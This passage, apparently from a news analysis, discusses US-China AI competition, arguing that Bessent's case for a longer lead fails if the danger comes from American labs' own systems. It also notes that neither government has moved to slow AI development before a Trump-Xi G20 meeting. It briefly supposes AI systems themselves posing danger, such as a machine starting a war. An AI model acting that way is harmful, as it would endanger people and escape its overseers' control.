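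Bessent's position is consistent if the danger is misuse by others or a machine that starts a war, but it fails if the danger comes from the American labs' own systems, because a longer lead protects a country from those only if it uses the time to make them safer. As of early December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had announced anything that would slow the development of more capable AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.
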